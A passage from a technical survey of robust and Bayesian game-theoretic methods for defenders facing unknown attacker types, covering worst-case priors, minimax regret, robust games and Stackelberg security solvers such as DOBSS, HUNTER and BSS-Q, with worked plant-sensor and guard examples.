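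Hodges and Lehmann also considered a weighted average, (1 − λ) times the expected reward plus λ times the worst case. In the plant example, this is less useful than a floor on the worst case. The best p is 1 when λ is below 1/6 and 0.375 when λ is above 1/6, so a small change in λ can move the defender from one extreme to the other. The policies in between are as good as these two only when λ is exactly 1/6, whereas the floor can select any of them.

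Another compromise keeps the prior but optimises the average over only the worst outcomes, a measure called conditional value-at-risk. Eriksson and colleagues use the worst 25 per cent of outcomes across types. In the two-sensor plant, this is no more cautious than the plain expectation. Types A and B together make up only 20 per cent of the prior, so the worst quarter contains both of them, and their rewards always add up to 10 whatever p is. Type N fills the rest of the quarter and makes p = 1 the best choice. Using the worst 15 per cent instead gives the maximin policy. The measure gives protection here only if the percentage is smaller than the probability of an attack.

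This kind of caution can greatly reduce average reward. In 100 randomly generated two-player games, a gradient method that Eriksson and colleagues trained for expected reward averaged 6.01, while its risk-sensitive version averaged −4.21. Their risk-adjusted scores are harder to interpret, because the risk-sensitive version scores 23.73 on its worst quarter of outcomes, and the mean of the worst quarter cannot exceed the mean of all outcomes.

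### What a wrong prior costs

The defender can only estimate that one run in ten will meet an attacker of type A. Suppose type B does occur in one run in ten, but type A is more common than the defender thinks and type N is rarer by the same amount. If type A has true probability a, relying on sensor B earns 10a − 2.6 more units of reward than relying on sensor A. The defender's choice of sensor A therefore remains correct until a reaches 0.26, which is 2.6 times its estimate. Above that, the choice loses 0.1 units of reward for each further percentage point.

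A general bound follows from a short argument. Let q(θ) be the true probabilities and p(θ) the defender's prior. The total variation distance D between them is half the sum of the absolute differences:

D = ½ Σ_θ |q(θ) − p(θ)|.

Suppose all rewards V(π, θ) lie in an interval of length R with midpoint c. For any policy π, write U_true(π) and U_prior(π) for its expected reward under the two distributions. The differences q(θ) − p(θ) add up to zero, so subtracting the constant c from every reward changes nothing:

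U_true(π) − U_prior(π) = Σ_θ [q(θ) − p(θ)] · [V(π, θ) − c].

Each term V(π, θ) − c is at most R/2 in absolute value, so the absolute value of the whole sum is at most (R/2) · 2D = RD. Using the wrong prior therefore changes the expected value of any single policy by at most RD.

Now let π₀ be the best policy for the prior and π* the best policy for the true probabilities. The loss from deploying π₀ splits into three parts:

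U_true(π*) − U_true(π₀) = [U_true(π*) − U_prior(π*)] + [U_prior(π*) − U_prior(π₀)] + [U_prior(π₀) − U_true(π₀)].

The first and last brackets are each at most RD. The middle one is zero or negative because π₀ is the best policy for the prior, so the loss is at most 2RD. If training finds only a policy within ε of the best one for the prior, the middle bracket is at most ε and the bound becomes 2RD + ε.

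If the true probabilities are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, then D = ½(0.3 + 0.3 + 0) = 0.3 and R = 10, so the bound is 6. Relying on sensor A earns 0.5 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 6.0, and relying on sensor B earns 0.5 × 8 + 0.4 × 8 + 0.1 × 2 = 7.4, so the defender loses 1.4 by relying on A. The bound is much larger than this loss partly because it ignores sensor A's lead of 1.6 under the prior. Relying on A causes no loss until the change in probabilities is large enough to eliminate that lead.

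Kleine Buening and colleagues call this loss the Bayes-optimal regret and explain it geometrically. A fixed policy's expected reward is a linear function of the probabilities. The best achievable reward is the maximum of many such functions, so it is convex. The loss is the gap between the best achievable reward and the expected reward of the policy chosen for the prior. It is zero when the true probabilities match the prior and never shrinks as they move away in a fixed direction.

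The bound assumes that q is fixed and that the defender has estimated it badly. But if attackers study the deployed policy before deciding whether to attack, q depends on the policy. A defender who always relies on sensor A might then face type A in every run. D would be 0.9 and the actual loss 8, but the bound would be 18, which is uninformative because it exceeds the whole range of rewards.

### The least favourable prior

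A defender who fears this can look for the least favourable prior. Each prior has a Bayes value, which is the highest expected reward any policy can achieve under that prior, and the least favourable prior is the one with the lowest Bayes value. In the plant, it puts probability 0 on type N and 0.5 on each of types A and B. The defender's expected reward under this prior is 5 whatever p is, just as it is against the blind intruder who corrupts each sensor half the time. The Bayes value is therefore 5, which is also the maximin value.

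One half of this equality holds in any game, because a policy's lowest reward over the types cannot exceed its weighted average over them, whatever the weights. The Bayes value of any prior is therefore an upper bound on the reward a policy can guarantee. The prior (0, 0.5, 0.5) has a Bayes value of 5, and the 0.375 mixture guarantees 5, so both the prior and the mixture are optimal. The prior gives type N no weight because the mixture earns 8.75 against N, so Nature would only raise the defender's average by including it.

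The other half, that some prior lowers the ceiling to the best guarantee, is a minimax theorem. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove it for a finite set of MDPs with finitely many states and actions, a known reward function and a fixed horizon. In such a problem, a randomised policy is equivalent to a random choice among deterministic policies, so the expected reward is linear in both the probabilities of that choice and the prior. Von Neumann's theorem on finite zero-sum games then applies. The same argument works for expected regret. Each fixed attacking behaviour turns the plant into one MDP, so the result also holds for a finite list of attackers. Kleine Buening and colleagues left open whether it holds for infinite families of priors. *Information-Theoretic Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning based on Duality* (2024) extends the result to continuous states and actions under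 further conditions, such as continuity of the regret.

The least favourable prior is not a forecast, since nobody running the plant believes that every run will come under attack. It also differs from a uniform prior, which expresses ignorance by giving each of the three types probability 1/3. Under the uniform prior, the expected reward is (18 + 2p)/3. This is highest at p = 1, where the defender's worst-case reward is 0.

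### Why a best response to the worst prior is not enough

Even though the two values are equal, training the best policy against the least favourable prior can produce a policy with a very poor worst case. Under that prior, (0, 0.5, 0.5), every p earns 5, so always relying on sensor A (p = 1) is a best response, yet its worst case is 0. If an RL algorithm were trained on runs drawn from this prior, the expected reward would not favour p = 0.375 over p = 1. The algorithm might well settle on p = 1, because some deterministic policy is optimal for any fixed prior.

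The prior (0, 0.5, 0.5) is also least favourable for regret, with an expected regret of 4 at every p. However, the minimax-regret policy is p = 0.5 and the maximin policy is p = 0.375, so a defender cannot recover either policy from the prior alone.

Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that a best response to the worst prior may not be the minimax policy. When there are finitely many policies, they explain, the worst prior lies at a corner where at least two best responses meet, and the minimax policy has to be a mixture of them. They plot a task with two possible MDPs in which one best response does well if the first MDP is likely and badly if the second is, and the other does the reverse. The minimax policy has the same regret whatever the true probabilities are. According to Villin and colleagues, the maximin policy is guaranteed at least its worst-case value under every prior on the list,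 while a best response to the worst prior is guaranteed that value only if that prior is the true one.

The defender therefore has to compute the policy and the prior together. Kleine Buening and colleagues give two methods. The first, gradient descent-ascent, repeatedly samples a few MDPs from the current prior, adjusts the policy to reduce its regret on them, then shifts the prior towards the MDPs on which the policy has high regret. In the two-sensor plant, the policy and prior would oscillate, since a high p shifts probability towards type A, which lowers p, which shifts probability towards type B. The final pair may not be good, so the algorithm returns a pair picked at random from the whole run.

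For a finite set of MDPs and a policy with separate softmax parameters for every history, gradient descent-ascent provably comes close to a stationary point, which is roughly a policy that no small change would improve much in the worst case. The bound on the number of steps grows at least as fast as the tenth power of the horizon. The guarantee doesn't cover neural-network policies or infinite sets of MDPs.

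The second method discards priors that cannot be the worst. It needs a subroutine that returns the best policy for any given prior, so it suits short problems. In the plant it would start at the central prior, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The best response there is to rely on sensor A, a policy with regrets of 0, 8 and 0 against types N, A and B. This policy would have less regret under any prior with less weight on type A, so no such prior can be the worst, and the method discards every prior that gives type A less than 1/3. The centre of the remaining region is (2/9, 5/9, 2/9), where the best response is to rely on sensor B, and the next cut removes every prior that gives type B less than about 0.15. With high probability, each cut removes at least a third of the remaining volume. The minimax mixture combines the best responses found near the worst prior.

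The experiments compare the results with those of ordinary priors. In a bandit problem, the agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines with unknown chances of winning. With a discount factor of 0.9, the worst prior for each machine was close to Beta(0.8, 0.8), which puts slightly more weight on very good and very bad machines than the uniform Beta(1, 1) does. This prior changed with the discount factor and the number of machines, so a defender could not look it up once and reuse it.

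In five sets of 16 random MDPs, the minimax policy had clearly lower worst-case regret than the best response to a uniform prior. This was expected, because the minimax policy minimises worst-case regret. A harder test used MDPs with five states and a horizon of 1,000 steps, where the search was only approximate and had no guarantee on its result. Over six different priors taken together, the minimax policy was more robust than both the best response to the uniform prior and the best response to the worst prior.

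### Worst-case priors over unfamiliar partners

Villin and colleagues applied the method to unknown agents instead of unknown environments. In ad hoc teamwork, an agent has to cooperate with partners it has never met. Although the partners are not attackers, the agent's problem has the same form as the defender's: it has a list of possible behaviours but no reliable frequencies for them, and its policy stays fixed after training. They trained one policy to maximise worst-case reward, one to minimise worst-case regret and one to maximise average reward over a uniform prior. For the first two, they used gradient descent-ascent, which shifted the prior towards partners with whom the policy was doing badly.

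The first test was a three-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, the players earn 4 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 5 and the other earns nothing. The training partners were nine simple strategies, such as always defecting or copying the other player's last move. The new partners were 512 random strategies close to those nine.

| Policy trained for | Average, training partners | Worst case, training partners | Largest regret, training partners | Average, new partners | Worst case, new partners | Largest regret, new partners |
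|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case reward | 7.69 | 3.00 | 9.00 | 8.34 | 3.00 | 9.00 |
| Worst-case regret | 8.23 | 2.26 | 3.79 | 7.96 | 2.78 | 4.35 |
| Uniform prior | 8.54 | 2.00 | 4.97 | 8.07 | 2.48 | 5.63 |

With the training partners, each policy came first on its own criterion, as the theory requires. With new partners, the maximin policy also had the best average, but its largest regret was by far the worst. It had trained almost entirely against its least favourable partner, which always defects, so it never learned how to respond to a partner who cooperates. Villin and colleagues suspect that a policy with the same worst case and less regret exists. One way to look for it would be to maximise the average subject to a floor of 3.00, because that criterion still gives weight to the cooperative partners.

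They also prove that a guarantee on the training list extends to partners near the list. If every new partner's behaviour is within a distance ε of some listed one, the worst-case reward falls by less than εT²r/2, where T is the number of rounds and r the largest reward in a round. For regret, the bound is εT²r. In the prisoner's dilemma they set ε = 0.5, with T = 3 and r = 5, so the worst-case reward could fall by up to 11.25. This is more than the original guarantee of 3.00, so the theorem guaranteed nothing there, although the measured worst case did not fall. The bound is weaker for longer runs because it grows with T².

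The second test was a video game in which two cooks with a partial view of the kitchen make and deliver tomato soup. The training partners and the new partners came from two separately trained populations of ten neural networks each. The figures are averages over two kitchen layouts and three training runs.

| Policy trained for | Average, training partners | Worst case, training partners | Average, new partners | Worst case, new partners |
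|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case reward | 266.9 | 225.3 | 195.7 | 66.0 |
| Worst-case regret | 232.0 | 144.3 | 172.2 | 65.1 |
| Uniform prior | 209.7 | 96.8 | 151.4 | 33.6 |

The policy trained on a uniform prior lost even on the training average, the measure it was meant to maximise. An exact solution could not lose on that measure, so part of the advantage must come from better training rather than from the criterion. Villin and colleagues suggest that the shifting prior acts as a curriculum, presenting partners to the learner in a helpful order. They also suspect that their estimates of the best possible reward, which the regret policy needs, were too rough. Each estimate took a separate training run of ten million steps, so using regret takes a lot of computation when the list of types is long.

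The maximin policy's worst case fell from 225.3 with the training partners to 66.0 with the new ones, still about twice that of the uniform-prior policy. On a third set of partners, from a public benchmark, the maximin policy's worst case was 224.9 and the uniform-prior policy's was 106.3. Training against the worst prior helped with unfamiliar partners in every comparison, but the worst case on the training partners was a poor predictor of the worst case on others. The new partners were also still trying to make soup, and a saboteur could differ much more from the training partners than they did.

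### Games without a prior

The methods so far use a prior somewhere, if only as Nature's move. Aghassi and Bertsimas removed it from the definition of the game in *Robust game theory* (2006). Their players know only that the unknown payoff parameters α lie in a bounded set. Player i takes the other players' strategies as given and chooses its own strategy x to maximise

min over α of f_i(α; x, x₋ᵢ),

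where f_i is its payoff and x₋ᵢ stands for the others' strategies. If every player is doing this at once, the strategies form a robust-optimization equilibrium.

Every ex post equilibrium is a robust-optimization equilibrium, because a strategy that is best for every value of α also has the highest minimum payoff over α. The two-sensor plant is a counterexample to the converse. An ex post equilibrium would have to set p = 1, the only best response to type N. Type A would then corrupt sensor A, and the best response to that is p = 0, so no ex post equilibrium exists. The 0.375 mixture, with both attackers corrupting what they can, is nevertheless a robust-optimization equilibrium.

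The robust-optimization and maximin policies coincide when a plant's attackers want only to do harm, but they can differ when an attacker has another aim. Suppose a thief wants to divert output and the defender does not know which valves he can reach. A maximin defender prepares for the most damaging use of any valves the thief might reach. A robust-optimization defender also assumes the worst about which valves he can reach, but expects him to use them to divert output.

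Crespi, Radi and Rocca (2020), in *Insights on the Theory of Robust Games*, acknowledge that worst-case play can look paranoid, since it amounts to assuming that Nature picks the unknown values to spite the player. They add a dial δ between 0 and 1. At 0 the player is certain of a single set of values, and at 1 it allows for the whole uncertainty set. In a more general version the centre is one probability distribution and the set around it contains others. Applied to the plant, a defender with dial δ considers every distribution of the form

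(1 − δ) × prior + δ × (any distribution over the types),

and maximises its lowest expected reward over all of them. The minimum puts the δ share on whichever type is worst, which gives the same weighted average of expectation and worst case as before, with δ in place of λ. A defender who thinks there is less than a one-in-six chance that its prior is worthless should rely on sensor A, and a more doubtful one should use the 0.375 mixture.

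Crespi and colleagues also measure the opportunity cost of uncertainty, which is what a player would gain from reducing its uncertainty while the others keep their strategies. They prove that a robust-optimization equilibrium is always an approximate Nash equilibrium of the game without uncertainty, in which no player could gain more than this opportunity cost by changing its strategy. The plant's maximin defender would earn 9.0 instead of 8.0 if it trusted its prior, so its opportunity cost is 1. Removing the prior can also make the outcome harder to predict. In one of their examples, two competing firms have a single, symmetric equilibrium without uncertainty and several equilibria with it, some of them asymmetric.

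### Whether to use a prior

The main argument for a prior is that a defender who knows anything about the probabilities loses a lot of reward by ignoring them. The maximin policy is the same whether attacks occur once in five runs or once in five million. At one in five, using it loses 1 unit of reward per run. If attacks almost never happened, it would lose 1.25 units per run, since the controller would earn 8.75 instead of 10, with almost no benefit to the defender. A prior also prevents a single extreme type from determining the policy, and it can be quite far off before the error matters, as with type A's 0.1 and 0.26.

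The first argument against relying on a prior is that its probabilities are hard to justify. Records of past incidents help estimate the probability of common attacks but not of one that nobody has tried. A uniform prior makes the answer depend on how the defender lists the types. With types N, A and B equally likely, the best choice is sensor A. If the defender's list distinguishes three ways of corrupting sensor A, with the same effect on reward, a uniform prior over the five entries gives sensor A's attackers a total probability of 0.6. Relying on sensor A then earns 4.0 and relying on sensor B earns 6.8, although the plant and its possible attackers have not changed. Splitting a type into duplicates does not change the maximin and minimax-regret policies.

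The other argument is that attackers can choose which sensor they are able to corrupt. Assigning probability 0.1 to each of types A and B makes sense if an intruder's reach is a matter of luck, but less sense if intruders find out which sensor the controller prefers and then acquire the means to corrupt it. The charge of paranoia is weaker here than in a market with uncertain costs, because an attacker may really aim to harm the defender.

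These two arguments apply mostly to the question of who attacks, and less to the question of how often anyone does. A defender can put a prior on the second question and assume the worst about the first. In the plant, this means merging types A and B into type E, with probability 0.2. Always relying on sensor A then earns 8.0, as before. If type E is blind, the expected reward for any p is

0.8 × (8 + 2p) + 0.2 × min(8 − 8p, 2 + 8p),

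which equals 8.0 for every p from 0.375 to 1. The 0.375 mixture therefore costs nothing on average and still guarantees 5. If attacks are rarer than one run in five, relying on sensor A has the higher average again, and the defender is back to deciding how much a floor is worth.

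## Solving small games in which the defender commits first

An organisation that deploys a policy with frozen weights has committed to that policy, which will not change in response to an attacker who probes the system or watches it for months. The situation therefore fits a commitment game, in which each attacker type learns the defender's strategy and then does whatever is best for itself.

The methods in this section require a small number of actions, but the controller can be complex. Each of the defender's actions can be a whole policy, such as "run the controller that relies on sensor A", and simulation can supply the reward for each pairing of a policy with an attack.

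When every attacker only wants to do harm, such a game is easy to solve even with many attacker types. The defender's expected reward against each type is the lowest of several linear functions of the defender's probabilities, one for each attack. A linear program, which maximises a linear quantity subject to linear constraints, can quickly maximise a weighted sum of these minima. The two-sensor plant is an example, and a reward floor only adds more linear constraints. The game is harder to solve when an attacker has aims of its own, like the thief who diverts output.

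### A guard, two targets and two attackers

A defender has one guard, who each night covers target 1 with probability c and target 2 otherwise. An attack on a covered target does no damage and earns the attacker nothing. If the target is uncovered, the defender loses 10 at target 1 or 6 at target 2. Attacker X values targets 1 and 2 at 10 and 4, attacker Y values them at 3 and 6, and the defender is equally likely to face either. Both attackers know c, but not which target the guard is covering that night.

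X expects 10(1 − c) from target 1 and 4c from target 2, so it prefers target 1 when c is below 10/14 = 5/7. Y expects 3(1 − c) from target 1 and 6c from target 2, so it prefers target 1 when c is below 3/9 = 1/3. These two switching points divide the range of c into three parts.

| Probability c of covering target 1 | X hits | Y hits | Defender's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Target 1 | Target 1 | 10(1 − c), which is above 6.67 |
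| Between 1/3 and 5/7 | Target 1 | Target 2 | 5 − 2c, which falls from 4.33 to 3.57 |
| Above 5/7 | Target 2 | Target 2 | 6c, which is above 4.29 |

In the middle row, the defender's average loss is the mean of 10(1 − c) from X and 6c from Y. The lowest average loss in the table is 25/7 ≈ 3.57, at the upper end of that row's range, c = 5/7, where the defender loses 20/7 ≈ 2.86 to X and 30/7 ≈ 4.29 to Y.

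At exactly c = 5/7, X is indifferent between the targets. The loss is 3.57 if X hits target 1 and 4.29 if it hits target 2. Most work on these games assumes that an indifferent attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour, and the result is called a strong Stackelberg equilibrium. Without this assumption, the guard game has no exact optimum, because the loss keeps falling as c approaches 5/7 and then jumps. *Computing the Strategy to Commit to in Polymatrix Games* (De Nittis et al., 2018) studies both ways of breaking ties and gives an exact algorithm for some classes of games in the pessimistic case, where ties go against the defender.

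The guard can avoid the tie with almost no increase in expected loss. At c = 0.71, X strictly prefers target 1 and the expected loss is 3.58. A mistake about X's preferences matters more. If X values target 2 at 5 instead of 4, it switches to target 2 once c exceeds 2/3, and a guard who chose c = 0.71 loses 4.26 whichever attacker it faces. Choosing c = 0.65 raises the expected loss to 3.70, but X then still attacks target 1 unless it values target 2 at more than 5.38.

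A maximin guard ignores what the attackers want and makes the two possible losses equal. Solving 10(1 − c) = 6c gives c = 10/16 = 0.625, and the loss is 3.75 whoever attacks. The Bayesian optimum lowers the average loss by 0.18, but it relies on X appearing half the time. At c = 5/7, an unmodelled attacker who always hits target 2 causes a loss of 6 × 5/7 = 4.29, which is 0.54 more than with the maximin guard.

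### What commitment is worth

Suppose instead that the guard and the attackers choose at the same time. In equilibrium, the guard still covers target 1 with probability 5/7 and Y still hits target 2, but X hits target 1 with probability only 3/4. Target 1 then receives 3/8 of all attacks. The guard loses 5/8 × 6 = 3.75 on average if he covers target 1 and 3/8 × 10 = 3.75 if he covers target 2, so he has no reason to change.

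Committing lowers the defender's loss from 3.75 to 3.57. In the simultaneous game, X cannot always attack target 1, because the defender would then do better by covering it every night. A defender who has committed cannot switch to this, so X can always attack target 1, which is better for the defender.

The gain can be much larger. Jain, Pita and colleagues, in *Bayesian Stackelberg Games and Their Application for Security*, give a game in which the first player chooses a or b and the second chooses c or d.

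| | c | d |
|---|---|---|
| a | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| b | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

The first number in each cell is the first player's reward. Action a always earns that player more than b, so in simultaneous play the first player chooses a, the other player answers with c, and the first player earns 2. If the first player commits to choosing a and b with equal probability, the other player prefers d and the first player earns 3.5. The best commitment chooses a two-thirds of the time and earns 3.67, so b is useful under commitment even though the first player would never choose it in simultaneous play.

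Von Stengel and Zamir proved that in a two-player game, the player who commits first earns at least as much as in any correlated equilibrium of the simultaneous game, a class that includes every Nash equilibrium. *Commitment to Correlated Strategies* gives a short proof of this result using linear programming.

### Why several attacker types make the problem hard

The guard game has four possible attack plans, since X and Y can each hit either target. One way to solve it is to find, for each plan, the best c at which neither attacker would prefer the other target.

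- If both hit target 1, c can be at most 1/3, and the lowest loss is 6.67.
- If X hits target 1 and Y hits target 2, the lowest loss is 3.57.
- If X hits target 2 and Y hits target 1, c would have to be at least 5/7 and at most 1/3, which is impossible.
- If both hit target 2, c must be at least 5/7, and the lowest loss is 4.29.

Each case is a linear program, and the best of the four solutions is the optimal commitment. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm introduced this method in 2006. It needs one linear program per attacker action when there is one attacker type, and nᴷ programs when there are K types with n actions each.

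Conitzer and Sandholm also proved that finding the best commitment against several types is NP-hard, so unless P equals NP, no algorithm can solve every such game in time polynomial in the game's size. Under the same assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee even a good approximation in many versions of the problem.

Having many types makes the game hard to solve only when the defender also has many actions. If the guard faced 50 types, there would be 2⁵⁰ plans, but each type would have at most one switching point, and 50 points divide the range of c into at most 51 intervals, which are easy to check. When the defender has many actions, the switching points become surfaces in a space with many dimensions, and there are too many cases to check.

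### The DOBSS program

*Playing Games for Security* (Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues, 2008) replaces the long series of linear programs with one larger program called DOBSS. DOBSS is a mixed-integer linear program, meaning its objective and constraints are linear but some variables must be whole numbers.

Write R(θ, i, j) for the defender's reward and C(θ, i, j) for the attacker's reward when the defender takes action i and an attacker of type θ takes action j. The program uses these variables:

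- x(i) is the probability with which the defender takes action i.
- q(θ, j) is 1 if type θ responds with action j, and 0 otherwise.
- a(θ) is the highest expected reward that type θ can get.
- z(θ, i, j) stands for the product x(i) · q(θ, j), which would otherwise make the program non-linear.

The objective is to maximise the defender's expected reward,

Σ_θ Σ_i Σ_j p(θ) · R(θ, i, j) · z(θ, i, j).

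The constraints hold for every type θ and all actions i and j.

1. **Σ_i Σ_j z(θ, i, j) = 1.** The defender's probabilities add up to 1.
2. **Σ_j z(θ, i, j) ≤ 1.** No single action has a probability above 1. This already follows from the first line.
3. **q(θ, j) ≤ Σ_i z(θ, i, j) ≤ 1.** If type θ responds with action j, all the probability in its part of z must belong to that response.
4. **Σ_j q(θ, j) = 1.** Each type picks exactly one action. It never needs to randomise, because once the defender has committed, some single action is always among its best responses.
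5. **0 ≤ a(θ) − Σ_i C(θ, i, j) · Σ_h z(θ, i, h) ≤ (1 − q(θ, j)) · M.** The inner sum over h equals x(i), and M is a very large number. This line makes each attacker choose what is best for itself.
6. **Σ_j z(θ, i, j) = Σ_j z(1, i, j).** The defender's probabilities are the same for every type as for type 1, since it cannot adjust its strategy to a type it has not seen.
7. **z(θ, i, j) lies between 0 and 1, q(θ, j) is 0 or 1, and a(θ) is any real number.**

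An example shows how the fifth line works. At c = 0.7, attacker X expects 3.0 from target 1 and 2.8 from target 2. The left-hand inequality requires a(X) to be at least 3.0, the larger of the two. The right-hand inequality has no effect on a target that X does not choose, because M is large. For the target X does choose, the right-hand side is 0, so a(X) can be no larger than X's expected payoff from that target. Only target 1 satisfies both conditions.

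At c = 5/7 both targets satisfy the constraints, and the program picks the one that gives the defender the higher reward. A defender who uses DOBSS therefore assumes that the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour, and should check how much the answer changes if the commitment moves slightly away from the tie.

The problem is still NP-hard, and in the worst case DOBSS has to search nᴷ combinations of responses. But each step of the search involves a program whose size grows with n times K, while each of the older method's nᴷ programs has about nᴷ constraints. The solver can also discard whole groups of combinations that provably cannot beat the best solution found so far.

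Paruchuri and colleagues compared the methods on a game in which a robot patrols a set of houses and several types of robber choose one to rob. They averaged each result over 20 random games and limited each game to 30 minutes. With two houses and 14 robber types, Conitzer and Sandholm's method took about 1,000 seconds and DOBSS took less than 0.1 seconds. With four houses, Conitzer and Sandholm's method could solve games with at most five types within the limit, while DOBSS solved games with 14 types within 400 seconds.

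With two and three houses, a method that finds the best equilibrium without commitment matched the best commitment, but with four its solutions were almost 8 per cent worse on average. A heuristic called ASAP was generally slower than DOBSS. More seriously, it wrongly reported that no solution existed in about a fifth of games with seven houses.

### Checkpoints at Los Angeles airport

The airport police in Los Angeles began using DOBSS in August 2007, through a program called ARMOR, to choose where to set up road checkpoints. That November they began using it for dog patrols too. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues) describes the game. The police are the defender, and the attacker types range from petty criminals to well-financed terrorists. The rewards depend on the chance of catching an attacker, the damage an attack would do and the type of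 attacker. The game is not zero-sum, partly because an attacker can gain publicity even if the police catch him.

The largest game had 784 actions for the police and eight for each of four attacker types. That makes 4,096 joint attack plans, which DOBSS represents with only 32 yes-or-no variables. It solved the game within 80 seconds, whereas the older method could handle at most two attacker types in 20 minutes.

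In the dog-patrol game, three units on an ARMOR schedule had a higher expected reward than six units that chose terminals uniformly at random. On one Friday, the expected rewards were 1.37 for the three units and −1.47 for the six. The model that produced the schedule also produced these figures, so they show the benefit of weighting targets by importance only if that model is right. Pita and colleagues put the same condition on their guarantee that the schedule makes the best use of the available units, "assuming the rewards are accurately modeled".

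There is less evidence from actual use. The police reported that ARMOR saved them work and replaced a routine of alternating checkpoints, which an observer could have predicted. Officers made several arrests at scheduled checkpoints, mostly of people carrying weapons in cars. Nobody could measure how many attacks the schedule prevented.

The police could force or forbid a checkpoint when they had special information. ARMOR warned them if a change conflicted strongly with the computed probabilities, because frequent changes would remove the guarantee. Operators of an automated controller would also lose the guarantee if they often overrode its random choices.

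Pita and colleagues also found that, with two attacker types and two checkpoints, the schedule's probabilities were the same for every prior between 0.1 and 0.9. The guard game helps to explain why. When the probability of X is above 0.375, the best choice is c = 5/7, because moving away from the switching point would either increase the loss from X or make X change targets. Below 0.375, the best choice jumps to c = 1/3. A defender can therefore misjudge the prior considerably without losing anything, as with the two sensors, and then lose a good deal from a small further error.

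### More types and continuous uncertainty

DOBSS scales poorly with the number of attacker types. *A Unified Method for Handling Discrete and Continuous Uncertainty* (Yin and Tambe, 2012) introduces HUNTER, a solver that assigns a response to one attacker type at a time. After each assignment, it calculates an upper bound on the payoff the defender could still get. If that bound is no higher than the payoff of a solution already found, HUNTER stops searching that branch.

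In the guard game, suppose the solver has already found that c = 0.7 gives a loss of 3.6. It then checks the case in which X hits target 2, which requires c to be at least 5/7. The loss is then at least 4.29, so the solver can drop the case without checking each of Y's responses. With more types, one such step can remove far more plans.

Yin and Tambe tested random games in which each side had five actions. HUNTER solved games with 50 types in 17.7 seconds on average, while neither DOBSS nor another recent solver finished within an hour. Games with 200 types took HUNTER about 19 minutes, and it examined about 5,300 partial plans in them, out of roughly 6 × 10¹³⁹ complete ones. HUNTER can also stop early with a known margin of error. With 100 types, it took 178 seconds to find the best solution, whose value averaged 60.2, and under 30 seconds to find one within 5 units of that value.

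A defender may also be unsure of continuous quantities, such as how much an attacker values a target. HUNTER handles these by drawing random samples and treating each as an equally likely type. If the guard thinks X's value for target 2 lies anywhere between 3 and 5, he can replace X with 20 versions of X that have different values in that range. The same approach works when the defender carries out its strategy imperfectly or the attacker observes it imperfectly, because both errors amount to changes in the reward tables.

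In all 30 random games with five targets and errors of both kinds, HUNTER with 100 samples found a better strategy than two earlier robust methods. The earlier methods lost about 5 units on average, and HUNTER improved on them by a modest 0.9 and 0.8 units. One of them, RECON, maximises the worst case over all errors, so a lower average was to be expected. HUNTER also solved a game with 100 types, made by combining five attacker types with 20 samples each, in under four minutes.

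### Games that last many steps

The guard makes one choice a night and faces the same game every night, but a controller's action usually changes its next state. Sengupta and Kambhampati (2020), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Markov Games*, extend commitment to games with changing states. Their model has a set of states, a prior over attacker types in each state, and rewards and transition probabilities that depend on both sides' actions. The defender commits to a mix of actions for every state. Each attacker type then faces an ordinary MDP, by the same reduction that Gleave and colleagues use, so it has a deterministic best response.

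The application is moving target defence, in which a system keeps changing its configuration so that what an attacker has learned about it may no longer be useful. Each change lowers the defender's payoff by an amount that depends on the current configuration, so a one-step game does not describe the problem well.

The BSS-Q algorithm learns a table of Q-values for each player. A Q-value is the expected discounted reward from taking a given pair of actions in a given state and following the current strategies afterwards. The algorithm repeats the following steps.

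1. The simulator picks a starting state s.
2. It draws an attacker type θ from the prior for that state.
3. The defender and the attacker choose actions d and x from their current strategies, with occasional random choices so that they try everything.
4. The simulator returns a reward r to each side and the next state s′.
5. The algorithm updates the defender's table by Q(s, d, x) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, d, x) + α · [r + γV(s′)], where α is a small learning rate and V(s′) is the current value of the next state. It updates the attacker's table in the same way.
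6. It treats the Q-values in state s as the reward tables of a one-step game, solves that game against all attacker types with a program like DOBSS, and stores the new strategies and values.
7. It repeats from step 2 in state s′.

The sixth step covers all the types, not only the one that has just acted, because a small change in the defender's mix can make the others switch attacks.

The main experiment used a web server that could run Python or PHP with either of two databases, giving four configurations. The three attacker types, based on published software vulnerabilities, were a database hacker with 269 actions, a "script kiddie" with 34 and a mainstream hacker with 48. Choosing one action for each type gives 439,008 possible joint plans. DOBSS keeps the types separate, which leaves 351 attack actions, and the solver could solve each one-step game within a second.

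| Method | Time for one trial (seconds) |
|---|---|
| Fixed strategies | 84 |
| BSS-Q | 151 |
| Learner that ignores the attacker's responses | 225 |
| Learner that computes Nash equilibria | More than 3,600 |

Over six trials, BSS-Q earned more than uniformly random switching in all four configurations. In two of them, it also beat both the learner that ignores the attacker's responses and the best previously published strategy, and it came close to the highest possible reward. In the other two, it did no better than that learner and could not be compared with the published strategy, which never used those configurations.

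The learner that ignored the attacker's responses failed because whenever it moved towards a configuration that had recently done well, the attacker switched to an attack on that configuration. In one configuration, it did worse than random switching. A second experiment, on where to place intrusion detectors in a cloud network, had only one attacker type, and BSS-Q had a smaller advantage. The Nash learner did slightly worse than BSS-Q in one state and about equally well in the others.

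Sengupta and Kambhampati offer a proof that BSS-Q converges to a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, but one step is doubtful. That step assumes an attacker's value in the next state is the highest that any defender mix would give it, but the defender picks the mix that is best for the defender. In the guard game, X would earn 10 if it could choose c, but it earns only 2.86 at the c that the guard prefers. It is safer to treat convergence as a result observed in these experiments than as a guarantee.

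The model also draws a new attacker type at every step, so the defender gains nothing by remembering earlier attacks. This suits a public web server with many unrelated visitors, but not a plant in which one intruder stays for the whole run.

### Learning what the attackers want

BSS-Q can learn the attackers' Q-values because it simulates the attackers and reads their rewards from the simulator. A defender facing real attackers sees at most their actions. *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi et al., 2026) examines whether a defender can learn a good commitment without knowing the attackers' payoffs or how common each type is.

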